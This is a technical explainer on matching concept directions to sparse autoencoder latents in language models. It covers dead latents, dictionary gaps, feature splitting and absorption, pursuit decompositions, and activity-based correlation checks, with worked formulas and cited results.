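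Jedryszek and Crook's shortcut, the cosine between a latent's encoder and decoder vectors, relies on the same idea. Both tests can fail when each encoder vector starts training as a copy of its decoder vector. This is common. In *Tokenized SAEs*, for example, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) start with a scaled copy. A latent that is dead from the first step gets no gradient, so its two vectors stay aligned and it looks alive. Counting how often latents fire avoids this mistake.

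### Activations with a large average

Death rates vary a lot between sites. With the same SAE settings, Simon and colleagues found almost no dead latents on GPT-2 and 72% on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures. They trace most of the difference to one ratio:

$$\gamma = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|}$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation and $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of each entry.

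For a latent with encoder vector $w$ and no bias yet, the pre-activation splits into two parts:

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \mu + w \cdot (x - \mu)$$

The first part is the same for every input. Since $w$ starts out as a random vector of length one, this constant differs from latent to latent with a standard deviation of $\|\mu\|/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. The second part varies between inputs, with a standard deviation of about $\|\sigma\|/\sqrt{d}$. Over 100,000 inputs, its highest value will be about 4.26 standard deviations above zero. A latent is dead if its constant is so negative that even this highest value can't bring the sum above zero. The factor $\sqrt{d}$ cancels, which leaves

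$$P(\text{dead by ReLU}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad C \approx 4.26$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

For AlphaFold3, $\gamma$ is about 15. The formula gives $\Phi(-0.284)$, so about 39% of latents start with pre-activations that are always negative. This share can never exceed 50%, because half of all random vectors have a positive dot product with the average. Many more latents are dead because they never reach the top *k*. With *k* = 64 and 8,192 latents, the corresponding formula, $\Phi(2.42 - C/\gamma)$, gives about 98%, which matches the rate measured at the start of training.

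Under the formula, the number of inputs checked has a much larger relative effect when $\gamma$ is small. At $\gamma = 15$, checking a million inputs instead of 10,000 lowers the predicted share of latents dead by ReLU from 40% to 38%. At $\gamma = 2$, it lowers the share from about 3% to 1%.

Simon and colleagues tested the prediction on 454 model-layer combinations across language, vision, protein and DNA models. The rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the initial death rate was 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK. The formula slightly overestimates death by ReLU at some layers, because real activations have more extreme values than a normal distribution and these occasionally bring a latent above zero.

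Training can revive dead latents, but some recover much faster than others. In artificial data with $\gamma = 20$, latents that were dead because others outranked them in the top-*k* selection recovered within about 200,000 steps, as the live latents' activations shrank. Latents with negative pre-activations recovered only as the bias that the SAE subtracts from each activation before encoding slowly approached the average activation. With $\gamma$ at 30 or more, 75 to 90% of latents were still dead after 2 million steps.

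Setting that bias to the average activation before training takes little computation, and it lowered the initial death rate on AlphaFold3 from 98% to below 5%. For someone checking a concept in a language model, $\gamma$ is usually a minor worry, because Simon and colleagues trained SAEs without dead latents on the middle layer of every language model they tried. Those SAEs read the residual stream, though, and the finding doesn't carry over to attention outputs.

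### Activations that fill only part of the space

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, measured how many dimensions activations really use. Their measure, the effective rank, starts from the singular values $\sigma_k$ of the centred activations, which describe the spread along each principal axis:

$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\!\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big)$$

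The effective rank is the full number of dimensions if the spread is equal along all axes, and 1 if it is all along one axis. Attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60% of their dimensions, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. Much of the reduction in rank comes from the output matrix that combines the attention heads' results.

Sites with a lower effective rank had more dead latents. The table shows the share of dead latents in SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 4,096 dimensions. These SAEs had about 64 latents active per token.

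| Site | Effective rank | 16,384 latents | 32,768 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7 attention output | 2,351 | 67% | 76% | 83% |
| Layer 7 residual stream | 3,664 | 0.02% | 0.06% | 0.15% |
| Layer 15 attention output | 2,506 | 42% | 55% | 67% |
| Layer 15 residual stream | 3,611 | 2% | 8% | 19% |
| Layer 23 attention output | 2,654 | 42% | 57% | 67% |
| Layer 23 residual stream | 3,634 | 0.15% | 0.09% | 0.08% |

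The SAE's settings affect the share of dead latents almost as much as the site does. For the layer 15 attention output, 15% of latents were dead in an SAE with 16,384 latents and 128 active, compared with 87% in one with 65,536 latents and 32 active. With the latter settings, even the residual stream at layer 15 had 61% dead. The death rate of one SAE is therefore a poor guide to that of another at the same site.

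A plausible explanation is that randomly chosen starting directions lie partly in dimensions where the activations hardly vary, so some latents' pre-activations are too weak to reach the top *k*. Wang and colleagues leave the cause open because their evidence is a correlation, but an experiment by Simon and colleagues supports this explanation. In Evo1, a DNA model, 4 of 4,096 axes account for 99% of the variance, and 73% of latents were dead at the start even after centring. Rescaling the activations to have equal variance along every axis eliminated these dead latents.

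To prevent dead latents, Wang and colleagues start all latents with directions in the part of the space where the activations vary most. For an SAE with a million latents on attention outputs, this cut the dead share from 87% to below 1% when combined with SparseAdam, an optimiser that updates a latent's weights only when they have a gradient. Without SparseAdam, many latents at that size still died.

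### Other remedies, and whether revived latents are useful

The most common remedy is an auxiliary loss, which trains the dead latents to reconstruct whatever the live ones missed. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* combined it with matching encoder and decoder vectors at the start of training. Up to 90% of latents died in its tests without such measures, but only 7% died with them in its largest SAE, which had 16 million latents. In *Explanations that Transfer*, the auxiliary loss cut the average number of dead latents from 2,713 to 38 out of 9,216. Allowing 256 active latents instead of 64 by itself lowered the share of dead latents from 29% to 4%.

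Brzozowski and Chung instead hold every latent's alignment score at exactly 1 throughout training. With this constraint, dead latents fell from about 20% to nearly zero in ReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents. Another method, resampling, periodically gives dead latents new weights based on examples that the SAE reconstructs badly.

A revived latent isn't necessarily useful. Wang and colleagues found that, at the largest sizes, the auxiliary loss left fewer dead latents than their new starting directions did, but reconstruction was worse. They conclude that many of the revived latents contributed little. Reconstruction error is therefore still worth comparing among SAEs with few dead latents.

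### What dead latents do to a match

If 70% of its latents are dead, a dictionary of 32,000 has about 9,600 left. The chance level barely changes, falling from 0.164 to 0.155 in a 768-dimensional model, but the number of concepts that can have their own latent falls by 70%.

The loss of concepts is usually smaller than that, because the surviving latents tend to cover whatever reduces the error most. Simon and colleagues measured it on ESM3, a protein model, at a layer where about three quarters of the latents were dead by the end of ordinary training. They counted how many of 187 known biological concepts had at least one latent that detected them well. An ordinary SAE with 8,192 latents covered 73, a centred SAE of the same size covered 127, and a centred SAE with only 2,048 latents covered 100.

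Their artificial data allow a more direct comparison, because the true directions are known. With $\gamma = 40$, the average best-match cosine for a true direction was 0.97 in a centred SAE and 0.38 in an ordinary one. The best match among a hundred random directions in the same 50 dimensions would average about 0.35, so cosine matching gave almost no evidence that the ordinary SAE had learned the true directions.

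Dead latents left in the search can also produce false matches. The risk depends on where their decoder vectors came from. A latent that was dead from the start keeps its random decoder vector, which rarely comes closer to the concept than chance. But Wang and colleagues' initialization method places all the random vectors in the 768 dimensions of greatest variation. If the concept direction also lies in those dimensions, the closest of 32,768 such vectors would have a cosine of about 0.16 with it by chance, compared with 0.07 if the vectors could point anywhere in 4,096 dimensions.

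Resampled latents carry a greater risk of false matches because their new decoder vectors may point towards real activations. One that dies again could have a high cosine with a concept direction without having learned the concept.

Dead latents can also distort histograms of cosines between two dictionaries. *Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal* speculates that the lower of its two clusters of best matches might consist of dead latents or noise. Suppose 70% of a dictionary's latents are dead, and that 60% of the live ones and none of the dead ones have a close counterpart in the other dictionary. Only 18% of the latents will then be in the histogram's upper cluster, and the live latents will seem much less reproducible than they are.

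### Testing for a gap

The reconstruction error gives a direct test of whether the dictionary covers a concept. The mean difference $v$ is the sum of the latents' contributions and the change in the mean error, $\Delta\varepsilon$. If the dictionary lacks the concept, the reconstructions of the positive and negative examples will hardly differ along $v$, and most of $v$ will be in the error. Two numbers describe this:

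$$r = \frac{\Delta\varepsilon \cdot v}{\|v\|^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \cos(\hat v, v), \quad \text{where } \hat v = v - \Delta\varepsilon$$

The first is the share of the mean difference that the SAE does not reconstruct. The second compares the direction of the reconstructed mean difference $\hat v$ with that of the original.

Both measures are needed because an SAE can find the right direction but rebuild it too weakly. Brzozowski and Chung describe how the usual penalty on large activations makes SAEs underestimate those activations. Suppose $v$ is (3, 4). If the SAE rebuilds it as (3, 0), then $r$ is 16/25, or 64%, and the cosine is 0.6, so part of the direction is missing. If the SAE rebuilds it as (1.08, 1.44), $r$ is again 64%, but the cosine is 1, so the direction is right and the vector is just too short, at 36% of its proper length.

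Every SAE leaves some variance unexplained, so $r$ needs a baseline. If an SAE typically leaves 25% unexplained, an $r$ of 0.25 is unremarkable. A better baseline is $r$ for several other concepts, computed from the same number of prompts.

Small samples can also distort $r$, because $v$ and $\Delta\varepsilon$ share the same sampling noise. To avoid this, one can compute $v_1$ from one half of the examples, and $v_2$ and $\Delta\varepsilon_2$ from the other half, then use

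$$r = \frac{\Delta\varepsilon_2 \cdot v_1}{v_2 \cdot v_1}$$

The noise in the two halves is independent, so it mostly cancels in both products. A further check is to compute the dot product of $v_1$ with the reconstruction error of each example in the second half. If the positive examples score clearly higher than the negative ones, the error contains information about the concept that the latents did not capture.

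A high $r$ with a low cosine shows a gap, but doesn't show that dead latents caused it. The best evidence for that would be a comparison with a second SAE that has the same site, training data and size but far fewer dead latents. If the best match has a higher cosine in the second SAE and $r$ is lower, dead latents are the likely cause. Few public collections include such a pair, so the comparison may require training a second SAE. A close match among the dead latents that the search left out is a weaker clue but easier to get, though it doesn't count if the SAE's developers used resampling.

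A large number of dead latents is poor evidence that any particular concept is missing. In one of Wang and colleagues' comparisons, an ordinary SAE had about 16,100 dead latents out of 32,768, while an SAE with better starting directions had only 4. Yet the normalised reconstruction error was 0.334 for the first and 0.317 for the second. In the directions where attention outputs hardly vary, the errors were also nearly the same, at 0.00350 and 0.00334. The ordinary SAE was therefore not missing any large part of the space, although the second SAE's 16,000 or so extra working latents could still have captured some rare concepts that barely affect the average error. Similarly, about two thirds of the latents in Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE were dead, but it still had an excellent latent for the Golden Gate Bridge.

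### Gaps from training data and dictionary size

An SAE learns to reconstruct a model's activations on the text the SAE is trained on, so a concept that is rare in that text may never get a latent. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of this in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, using Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. They trained two SAEs on the residual stream entering layer 13, each with 32,768 latents and trained on 400 million tokens. The SAEs differed only in their dataset. One used the Pile, which is mostly web text, and the other used LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations.

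They then computed a refusal direction from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, ran the same activations through each SAE, and took the mean difference of the reconstructions, which is the $\hat v$ of the gap test. The direction rebuilt by the chat-trained SAE had a much higher cosine with the original than the one rebuilt by the web-text SAE. They needed more than 32 latents from the web-text SAE to approximate the refusal direction better than a single latent from the chat-trained SAE did.

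This was hard to predict from the general quality scores. On chat data, the web-text SAE explained 75% of the variance and the chat-trained SAE 81%. Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful instructions are much rarer in web text than harmful content in general, so a latent for them would have done little to lower the web-text SAE's training loss.

The training data mattered more than the model. An SAE trained on the base model's activations on chat data reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on web text.

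This result comes from one small model, with one SAE per dataset. Galichin and colleagues later had difficulty rebuilding Gemma 2 2B's refusal direction from a base-model SAE, which fits the same pattern but doesn't show that the training data were responsible.

Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that between 35 and 45% of the latents in a public set of SAEs for GPT-2 mainly reconstruct common single tokens. These latents are alive, but they are unlikely to match a concept like refusal.

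A small dictionary can also have gaps simply because it has too few latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared two SAEs for GPT-2, one with 768 latents and one with 1,536. In the larger SAE, 657 latents had no close counterpart in the smaller one. The smaller dictionary evidently missed some of the model's structure, and an even larger one could reveal more.

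In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial activations from 16,384 known features, and they recommend testing SAEs with 4,096 latents on them. An SAE of that size has enough latents to give at most a quarter of the features their own. They explain that training then rewards latents that mix several features. A concept without its own latent may therefore have a moderate cosine with one of these mixed latents, and it is easy to mistake that latent for a noisy estimate of the right one.

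### A different random seed

Two SAEs trained on the same data with the same settings learn different latents if their random starting weights differ. In Paulo and Belrose's SAEs for Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents had a counterpart in a run with another seed. For a smaller SAE on Pythia-160M, 42% did. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of latents still appeared in only one.

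Many of the latents found in only one run had good explanations, so a single run probably misses some interpretable features. The latents that fired most often tended to appear in every run and the rarest in only one, so a missing match is weaker evidence when the concept is rare. Runs overlapped less with larger dictionaries and with TopK SAEs than with ReLU SAEs, and overlapped more with longer training.

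*Position* (2025), which argues that researchers should measure this consistency routinely, reports a more encouraging result for TopK SAEs with suitable settings, an average similarity of about 0.80 between matched latents. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 30% figure, which is the share of latents that met Paulo and Belrose's 0.7 threshold. If half of all pairs had a cosine of 1 and the other half 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only 50% would count as shared. Paulo and Belrose also apply their rule to encoder vectors as well as decoder vectors, which makes it stricter than a search that uses decoder vectors alone. The 30% figure therefore probably understates how often such a search would find a similar latent in another run.

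If $r$ is high and the best match is weak, a good next step is to repeat the search in an SAE trained with a different seed. If a matching latent appears in the second dictionary, the first result was partly due to chance. Checking that the seeds differ is worthwhile, because Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope collection used the same seed.

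## When one direction is spread over many features

A dictionary can cover a concept completely and still have no latent that points close to the concept direction. This happens when the direction is a sum of many features, because the cosine compares it with one feature at a time and each feature is only a small part of the sum.

### How low the best cosine can go

Suppose a concept direction is an equal sum of $n$ perpendicular feature directions, $v = d_1 + \dots + d_n$, each of length one. The dot product of $v$ with any one of them is 1, because the others contribute nothing. By Pythagoras the length of $v$ is $\sqrt{n}$, so

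$$\cos(v, d_i) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

If a direction is spread evenly over orthogonal features, its best cosine match is 0.5 for four features and 0.25 for sixteen. For forty features it is 0.16, which is about the best match for a random direction in a GPT-2 small SAE with 24,576 latents. The search would therefore appear to fail even if the dictionary contained all forty features.

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the decoder vectors of three nearly perpendicular latents in a Gemma model have a sum of length 1.724. This is very close to $\sqrt{3}$, the length for three perpendicular unit vectors. The latents' average cosine with their sum is therefore 0.57.

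Real features seldom contribute equally. With amounts of 3, 1, 1 and 1, the largest feature has a cosine of $3/\sqrt{12}$, or 0.87, so an uneven sum is easier to match. Overlap between the features also helps. If any two of them have a cosine of $c$ with each other, an equal sum has this cosine with each one:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)\,c}{n}}$$

| Features in the sum | Best cosine, perpendicular features | Best cosine, features overlapping at 0.15 |
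|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 64 | 0.13 | 0.40 |

If the features overlap, with a cosine of $c$ between each pair, the best cosine levels off at $\sqrt{c}$ as the number of features grows, instead of falling towards zero. Sampling noise lowers these values further. If noise limits the cosine to 0.82, a direction made of four perpendicular features would typically have a best match of about 0.41.

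### Splitting and absorption

One reason a direction can be spread over many features is that SAEs often divide a general concept among narrower latents, which is called feature splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* describes an early example in which a small SAE had one latent for base64 (a way of writing data as plain text) and a larger one had three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a simpler case in a Gemma 2 2B SAE, where one latent fired on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another on those starting with a capital "L".

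When an autoencoder has separate features for lowercase and uppercase words starting with L, the mean difference for "starts with L" depends on the mix of examples. If nine in ten examples are lowercase and the two feature directions are perpendicular, the mean difference has a cosine of 0.99 with the lowercase feature. With equal numbers, it has a cosine of 0.71 with each. Varying the examples is normally good practice, but here it lowers the highest cosine with any single feature.

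Chanin and colleagues also describe a less visible problem, feature absorption. In an SAE at layer 3, latent 6510 appears to detect tokens that start with S, but it doesn't fire on "short". Latent 1085 fires on variants of "short", and its decoder vector has a cosine of only 0.12 with a probe for the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the direction to the residual stream. Removing latent 1085 on "short" affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than removing any other latent. After the researchers took the probe direction out of its decoder vector, removing the latent had no significant effect.

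This happens because SAEs are trained to use few latents at a time. The word "short" always starts with S, so an SAE can store both the word and its first letter in one decoder vector and use one latent instead of two. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a small artificial model in which a general feature was active on 25% of inputs and a specific feature on 5%, always together with the general one. The SAE learned one latent that fired on the general feature except when the specific one was present, and another whose decoder vector was the sum of the two features' directions.

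In that model, the mean difference for the general feature is $f_0 + 0.2 f_1$, because a fifth of the positive inputs also have the specific feature. Its cosine with the general latent is 0.98, even though that latent misses a fifth of the positive inputs. So absorption can make a latent a much worse detector while hardly changing its cosine. The cosine falls more when no general latent remains and the concept is split among specific latents.

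### How features change with dictionary width

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* followed this process in SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents, trained on two text-embedding models. In the smallest SAE for one of them, a single latent fired on at least 88% of the inputs for each of the prefixes "ah", "ab", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 latents, the corresponding latent fired on all the "ah" inputs but only 24 to 39% of the inputs for each of the other prefixes, which now had their own latents. Its decoder vector was still mostly the general direction, with a weight of 0.92, so a cosine search would probably have missed the change. With 131,072 latents, a single latent again covered the whole family, firing on at least 93% of the inputs for each prefix.

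Most directions didn't split. About 70% of those in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match of at least 0.7 in every larger SAE. Related latents were also less similar in wider SAEs. Among latents for prefixes starting with "a", the median cosine between decoder vectors fell from 0.144 with about 32,000 latents to 0.008 with 131,072.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* is less optimistic about large dictionaries. It trained a second SAE on the decoder vectors of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents, to test whether those vectors were sums of simpler parts. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. If latents share parts in this way, a general direction for scientists might have moderate cosines with many latents for individual scientists. However, the second SAE explained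 only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, so these parts left out much of their content.

Differences in sparsity may explain some of the disagreement. The GPT-2 SAEs had about 35 to 44 active latents per token at every width, while the number in the embedding-model SAEs rose from 32 to 128 as width increased. When the smaller embedding-model SAEs also had 128, the general latent no longer disappeared temporarily. But the two papers studied different kinds of models, and the width experiment still needs to be repeated on residual streams. For now, it makes sense to search several widths and record the number of active latents at each.

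Steering results also give some evidence that split latents belong together. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* picked latents by their activation statistics, then added close neighbours by cosine similarity, giving less weight to more distant ones. With latents ranked by mean activation difference, adding neighbours raised the success rate of sentiment steering in Llama 2 7B from 59.7% to 62.7%. In Gemma 2 2B, most of the gains were about one percentage point or less. The neighbours seem to carry some of the concept, but add little to what the top latents already capture.

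### When the direction itself is a mixture

A mean difference can also spread over many features because the two sets of examples differ in many ways. Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* decomposed two steering vectors for GPT-2 XL, each made from a single pair of prompts. For the anger vector, one latent steered the model better than the whole vector, although it accounted for only 16% of the total latent activation on its token.

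The wedding vector was messier. It came from subtracting "I do not talk about weddings constantly" from "I talk about weddings constantly". At the word "weddings" alone, the SAE had two latents for the word, one for plurals, one for its final word piece and one that nobody could interpret. Other positions had latents for "talk", "about" and "constantly", and for the spaces that padded the shorter prompt. Steering with a hand-picked set of the interpretable latents worked much worse than steering with the original vector. Removing two directions for spaces from the original vector improved it.

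Paired prompts can help distinguish a consistent mixture of features from a concept that takes a different form in each pair. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) averages the cosine between each pair's difference and the mean difference. Suppose the mean difference is an equal sum of sixteen perpendicular features. The average is 1 if every pair differs in all sixteen, and 0.25 if each pair differs in only one. In both cases, the mean difference's best match in the dictionary has a cosine of 0.25. Noise also lowers the average, so a high value is more informative than a low one.

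### Why the encoder gives the wrong answer

One way to split a concept direction into features is to feed it to the SAE. Mayne and colleagues tested this at layer 14 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, where their corrigibility direction steered best. They held back 50 of their 340 prompt pairs for testing and used a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 latents.

The top latents were nearly the same as those for a vector of zeros, and they hardly changed when Mayne and colleagues tried six other behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal. Latents 4888 and 15603 came first and second every time. Anyone reading those lists as interpretations would have concluded that seven different behaviours were almost identical.

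Scaling the direction to the length of a normal activation doesn't fix this. Normal activations have a large negative component along latent 4888's direction, which the encoder cancels with a bias of 86.20 for that latent. Taking a difference of means removes this component, and scaling up the result cannot restore it.

The second problem is that the encoder cannot output negative amounts, which are common. Of the latents that fired on either kind of prompt, 51.2% fired more strongly on the negative prompts. The pattern held for the other behaviours too. Among the 100 latents whose activations changed most, between 44 and 58 fired more on the negative prompts.

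Because the encoder can't output negative activations, it can also produce false positives. The corrigibility direction has a large negative component along latent 14004, so it has a positive component along latent 3517, which points roughly the opposite way. The encoder sets latent 14004 to zero and activates latent 3517, even though 3517 has almost nothing to do with the prompts.

Mayne and colleagues also question whether one interpretation of a direction can be right for every activation. Adding the direction to an activation where feature 14004 is already active would reduce that feature, but adding it where 14004 is inactive might increase feature 3517 instead. If so, the direction's meaning would depend partly on the activation it is added to.

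### Gradient pursuit

Pursuit methods build the direction from decoder vectors without using the encoder. Matching pursuit, the simplest, starts with the whole direction as the remainder. It picks the feature direction with the largest dot product with the remainder and uses that dot product as the feature's coefficient. It then subtracts the scaled feature direction from the remainder and repeats. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains that each step leaves the remainder perpendicular to the feature just picked and reduces the error. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) builds the same procedure into an SAE's encoder to help it learn general and specific features together.

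Matching pursuit never revises its earlier coefficients, which is a problem when features overlap. Orthogonal matching pursuit refits all of them after every pick. Gradient pursuit, which Google DeepMind adapted for SAEs, replaces the full refit with one quick step:

$$c \leftarrow \max(0,\; c + \eta\, g), \qquad g = D^\top r, \qquad \eta = \frac{(Dg)\cdot r}{\|Dg\|^2}$$

The columns of $D$ are the decoder vectors picked so far, $c$ contains their coefficients, and $r$ is the remainder. The step size $\eta$ minimizes the error before the final step sets any negative coefficients to zero.

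The invented example from earlier has the dictionary $d_1 = (1, 0, 0)$, $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, $d_3 = (0, 0, 1)$ and the direction $v = (3, 1, 0.5)$. After three rounds, gradient pursuit gives coefficients of 2.52, 0.80 and 0.50. A full refit gives 2.25, 1.25 and 0.50, which are the true activation changes in case A. In case B, the second latent's activation didn't change, but pursuit would give the same coefficients because its only input is $v$.

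Gradient pursuit approximates the direction as a weighted sum of a few features, but these may include latents that never fire on the examples. The version above also excludes negative coefficients. To allow them, we would pick features by absolute value and drop the $\max$, but then "less of 14004" and "more of 3517" describe nearly the same vector, and we can't tell from geometry alone which description is right.

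### Encoding the examples first

As an alternative, Mayne and colleagues proposed encoding the examples before subtracting. This gives the activation changes $\Delta f_i$ from the mean-difference identity. Latent 14004 gets its large negative value, and latent 3517 stays near zero.

This method leaves out whatever the SAE doesn't reconstruct. It can also miss a change that occurs entirely below a latent's firing threshold. The list can also be very long, with no natural cutoff.

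Google DeepMind subtracted one SAE output from the other for the wedding prompts and used the difference as the steering vector. This vector did notably worse than the original at medium strengths and slightly better at low and high ones. They then narrowed it down to its most important latents and found that adding three to five latents active only on the negative prompt improved it drastically. They weren't sure why, but a method that allows only positive coefficients would have left those latents out.

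Gradient pursuit and subtracted encodings can agree. In *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors*, a blog post on Phi-3 Mini, both methods picked the same top two latents for refusal. Judging by the texts that activated them most, both latents were related to refusal, and one seemed to fire more on apologies. This agreement is encouraging, though the refusal vector came indirectly from the weights of a modified model. For sycophancy, three latents had a weaker effect than the original vector in Phi-3, and no sparse combination reproduced the steering in Gemma.

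When both methods are available, I would start with the subtracted encodings, because they show how the latents activated on the examples. Pursuit is more useful when someone has published only the vector, or for checking whether the dictionary could represent a direction that the encoder misses.

### Cleaning up or splitting the direction

Some recent methods change the direction before using it. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, scored each latent by the difference between its average activations on the two sets, divided by the sum of its variances. They multiplied the activations of the top *k* latents by a factor *m*, decoded, added the reconstruction error back, and recomputed the mean difference. By the same identity, the new direction is

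$$v' = v + (m - 1)\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \Delta f_j\, d_j$$

In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the steering success of mean differences by 2 to 16 percentage points across six concepts. Each concept had 50 test prompts, so a 2-point gain is one prompt. Zhao and colleagues also had to search many values of *k* and *m*, so the smaller gains may be luck.

A direction cleaned up in this way can't be used to check a match, because the method adds the dictionary's own features to it. If $v$ is an equally weighted sum of sixteen perpendicular features, multiplying one feature's weight by 10 raises the cosine with that feature from 0.25 to 0.93, even though the concept is no better represented than before.

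Hiramatsu and colleagues instead trained an SAE with 16 latents on the differences between positive and negative activations, pairing each positive activation with the most similar negative one in its batch. They left out the decoder bias so that every reconstruction is only a sum of decoder vectors. For the medical direction at layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, four latents passed their filters, covering cell signalling, treatments, research findings and diseases.

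A language model tested whether these parts were purer than the whole by naming the main concept that each steering vector introduced into 128 responses. The average similarity between the names was 0.33 for the four parts and 0.21 for the mean difference. Singular value decomposition, an older way to find the main axes in data, scored 0.45 with three different parts, so a high score doesn't show that a method has found the true components. More latents also gave finer concepts, so there may be no single correct number of parts. This SAE learns from the same labelled examples as the direction, so it can show that the direction is a mixture but can't confirm it independently.

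### Telling a spread concept from a missing one

A spread concept and a missing one can have the same best-match cosine. The test for a dictionary gap can distinguish them because it measures how well the whole SAE rebuilds the direction. If a direction $v$ is an equal sum of sixteen features that the SAE has learned well, its best-match cosine is 0.25, but the rebuilt direction $\hat v$ has a cosine near 1 with $v$. For a missing concept, both cosines are low.

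When the rebuilt direction is good, it is worth finding out which latents are responsible. Taking the dot product of the mean-difference identity with $v$ gives each latent a share:

$$s_i = \frac{\Delta f_i\,(d_i \cdot v)}{\|v\|^2}$$

The shares and the unreconstructed fraction $r$ add up to 1. Sorting the shares shows how many latents it takes to reach a chosen total, such as 80%. If the texts for those latents are about topics such as surgery, drugs and infections, a medical concept has split across them. If half of the latents have texts about citations and long sentences, the direction is a mixture. The ranking should come from one half of the examples and the shares from the other, because some latents will rank highly by luck.

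Chanin and colleagues test for splitting by training a classifier on the best one, two, three or more latents. They score the classifier with F1, which combines how many of the true cases it catches with how many of the cases it flags are correct. For "starts with L", F1 jumped when they went from one latent to two. A jump like this suggests that the extra latent covers cases that the first one misses.

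A good fit from pursuit is weaker evidence than a good match to a single feature, because enough features can approximate almost any direction. In a GPT-2 small SAE with 24,576 latents, the best single feature captures about 2% of a random direction's squared length. If each additional feature captures a similar share of the remainder, sixteen features will reach a cosine of about 0.55 with a random direction. A pursuit result therefore needs its own chance level, measured by running pursuit for the same number of rounds on unrelated directions.

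Different directions can apparently have similar effects, which would be a third explanation for low cosines. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) compared its steering vectors for two image edits, a smile and an anime style, with vectors from an SAE-based method. The cosines were close to zero, although both methods are meant to produce the same edits. This suggests that a direction that works for steering need not be the one the SAE learned.

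The best evidence that an SAE lacks a concept comes from a second SAE that has it. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* found a latent for the phrase "make sure" in a GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 latents. The closest latents in an SAE half that size had cosines of only about 0.3 with it. Where the "make sure" latent was active, the smaller SAE's squared error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, compared with 0.29 higher for the larger SAE. Both found the phrase somewhat harder to reconstruct, but the larger increase in the smaller SAE suggests that none of its latents, alone or combined, was a good substitute.

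## Checking by activity and by intervention instead of by angle

A cosine depends only on the weights of the two vectors, so it cannot show when a latent fires or how changing it affects the model's output. Running text through the model shows whether the concept direction and the latent respond to the same tokens. Adding or removing each of them shows whether they affect the output in similar ways. Both checks take more work than computing a cosine, but they can confirm a match that the angle misses, and they sometimes show that a near-perfect cosine is misleading.

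### Comparing activity on the same tokens

To compare activity, one computes two numbers for every token in a set of texts. One is the concept score $s_t = h_t \cdot u$, where $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$ and $u$ is the concept direction scaled to length one. The other is the latent's activation on the same token, $f_j(t)$. The match is then the correlation between the two lists:

$$r_j = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - \bar s)\,(f_j(t) - \bar f_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar s)^2 \;\sum_t (f_j(t) - \bar f_j)^2}}$$

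This works across sites because each list has one entry per token, so the two sites don't need to share coordinates or even have the same width. A direction from the residual stream at layer 8 can be compared with latents for the attention output at layer 20, or even with latents for a different model if both models split the text into the same tokens. If they don't, one can use a single average or maximum per text.

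At a single site, angle and activity are related. Suppose that the latents' activations are uncorrelated with one another and with the reconstruction error. Putting the SAE's equation for $h_t$ into the concept score then gives

$$r_j = (d_j \cdot u)\,\frac{\sigma_j}{\sigma_s}$$

where $\sigma_j$ and $\sigma_s$ are the standard deviations of the latent's activation and of the score. The first factor is the cosine. The second is large for latents that vary a lot. If $\sigma_s$ is 2, a latent with a cosine of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has a correlation of only 0.15, while one with a cosine of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 4 has a correlation of 0.6. The two measures can therefore rank the same latents differently even if nothing has gone wrong. Real latents are also correlated with one another, which loosens the relation further.

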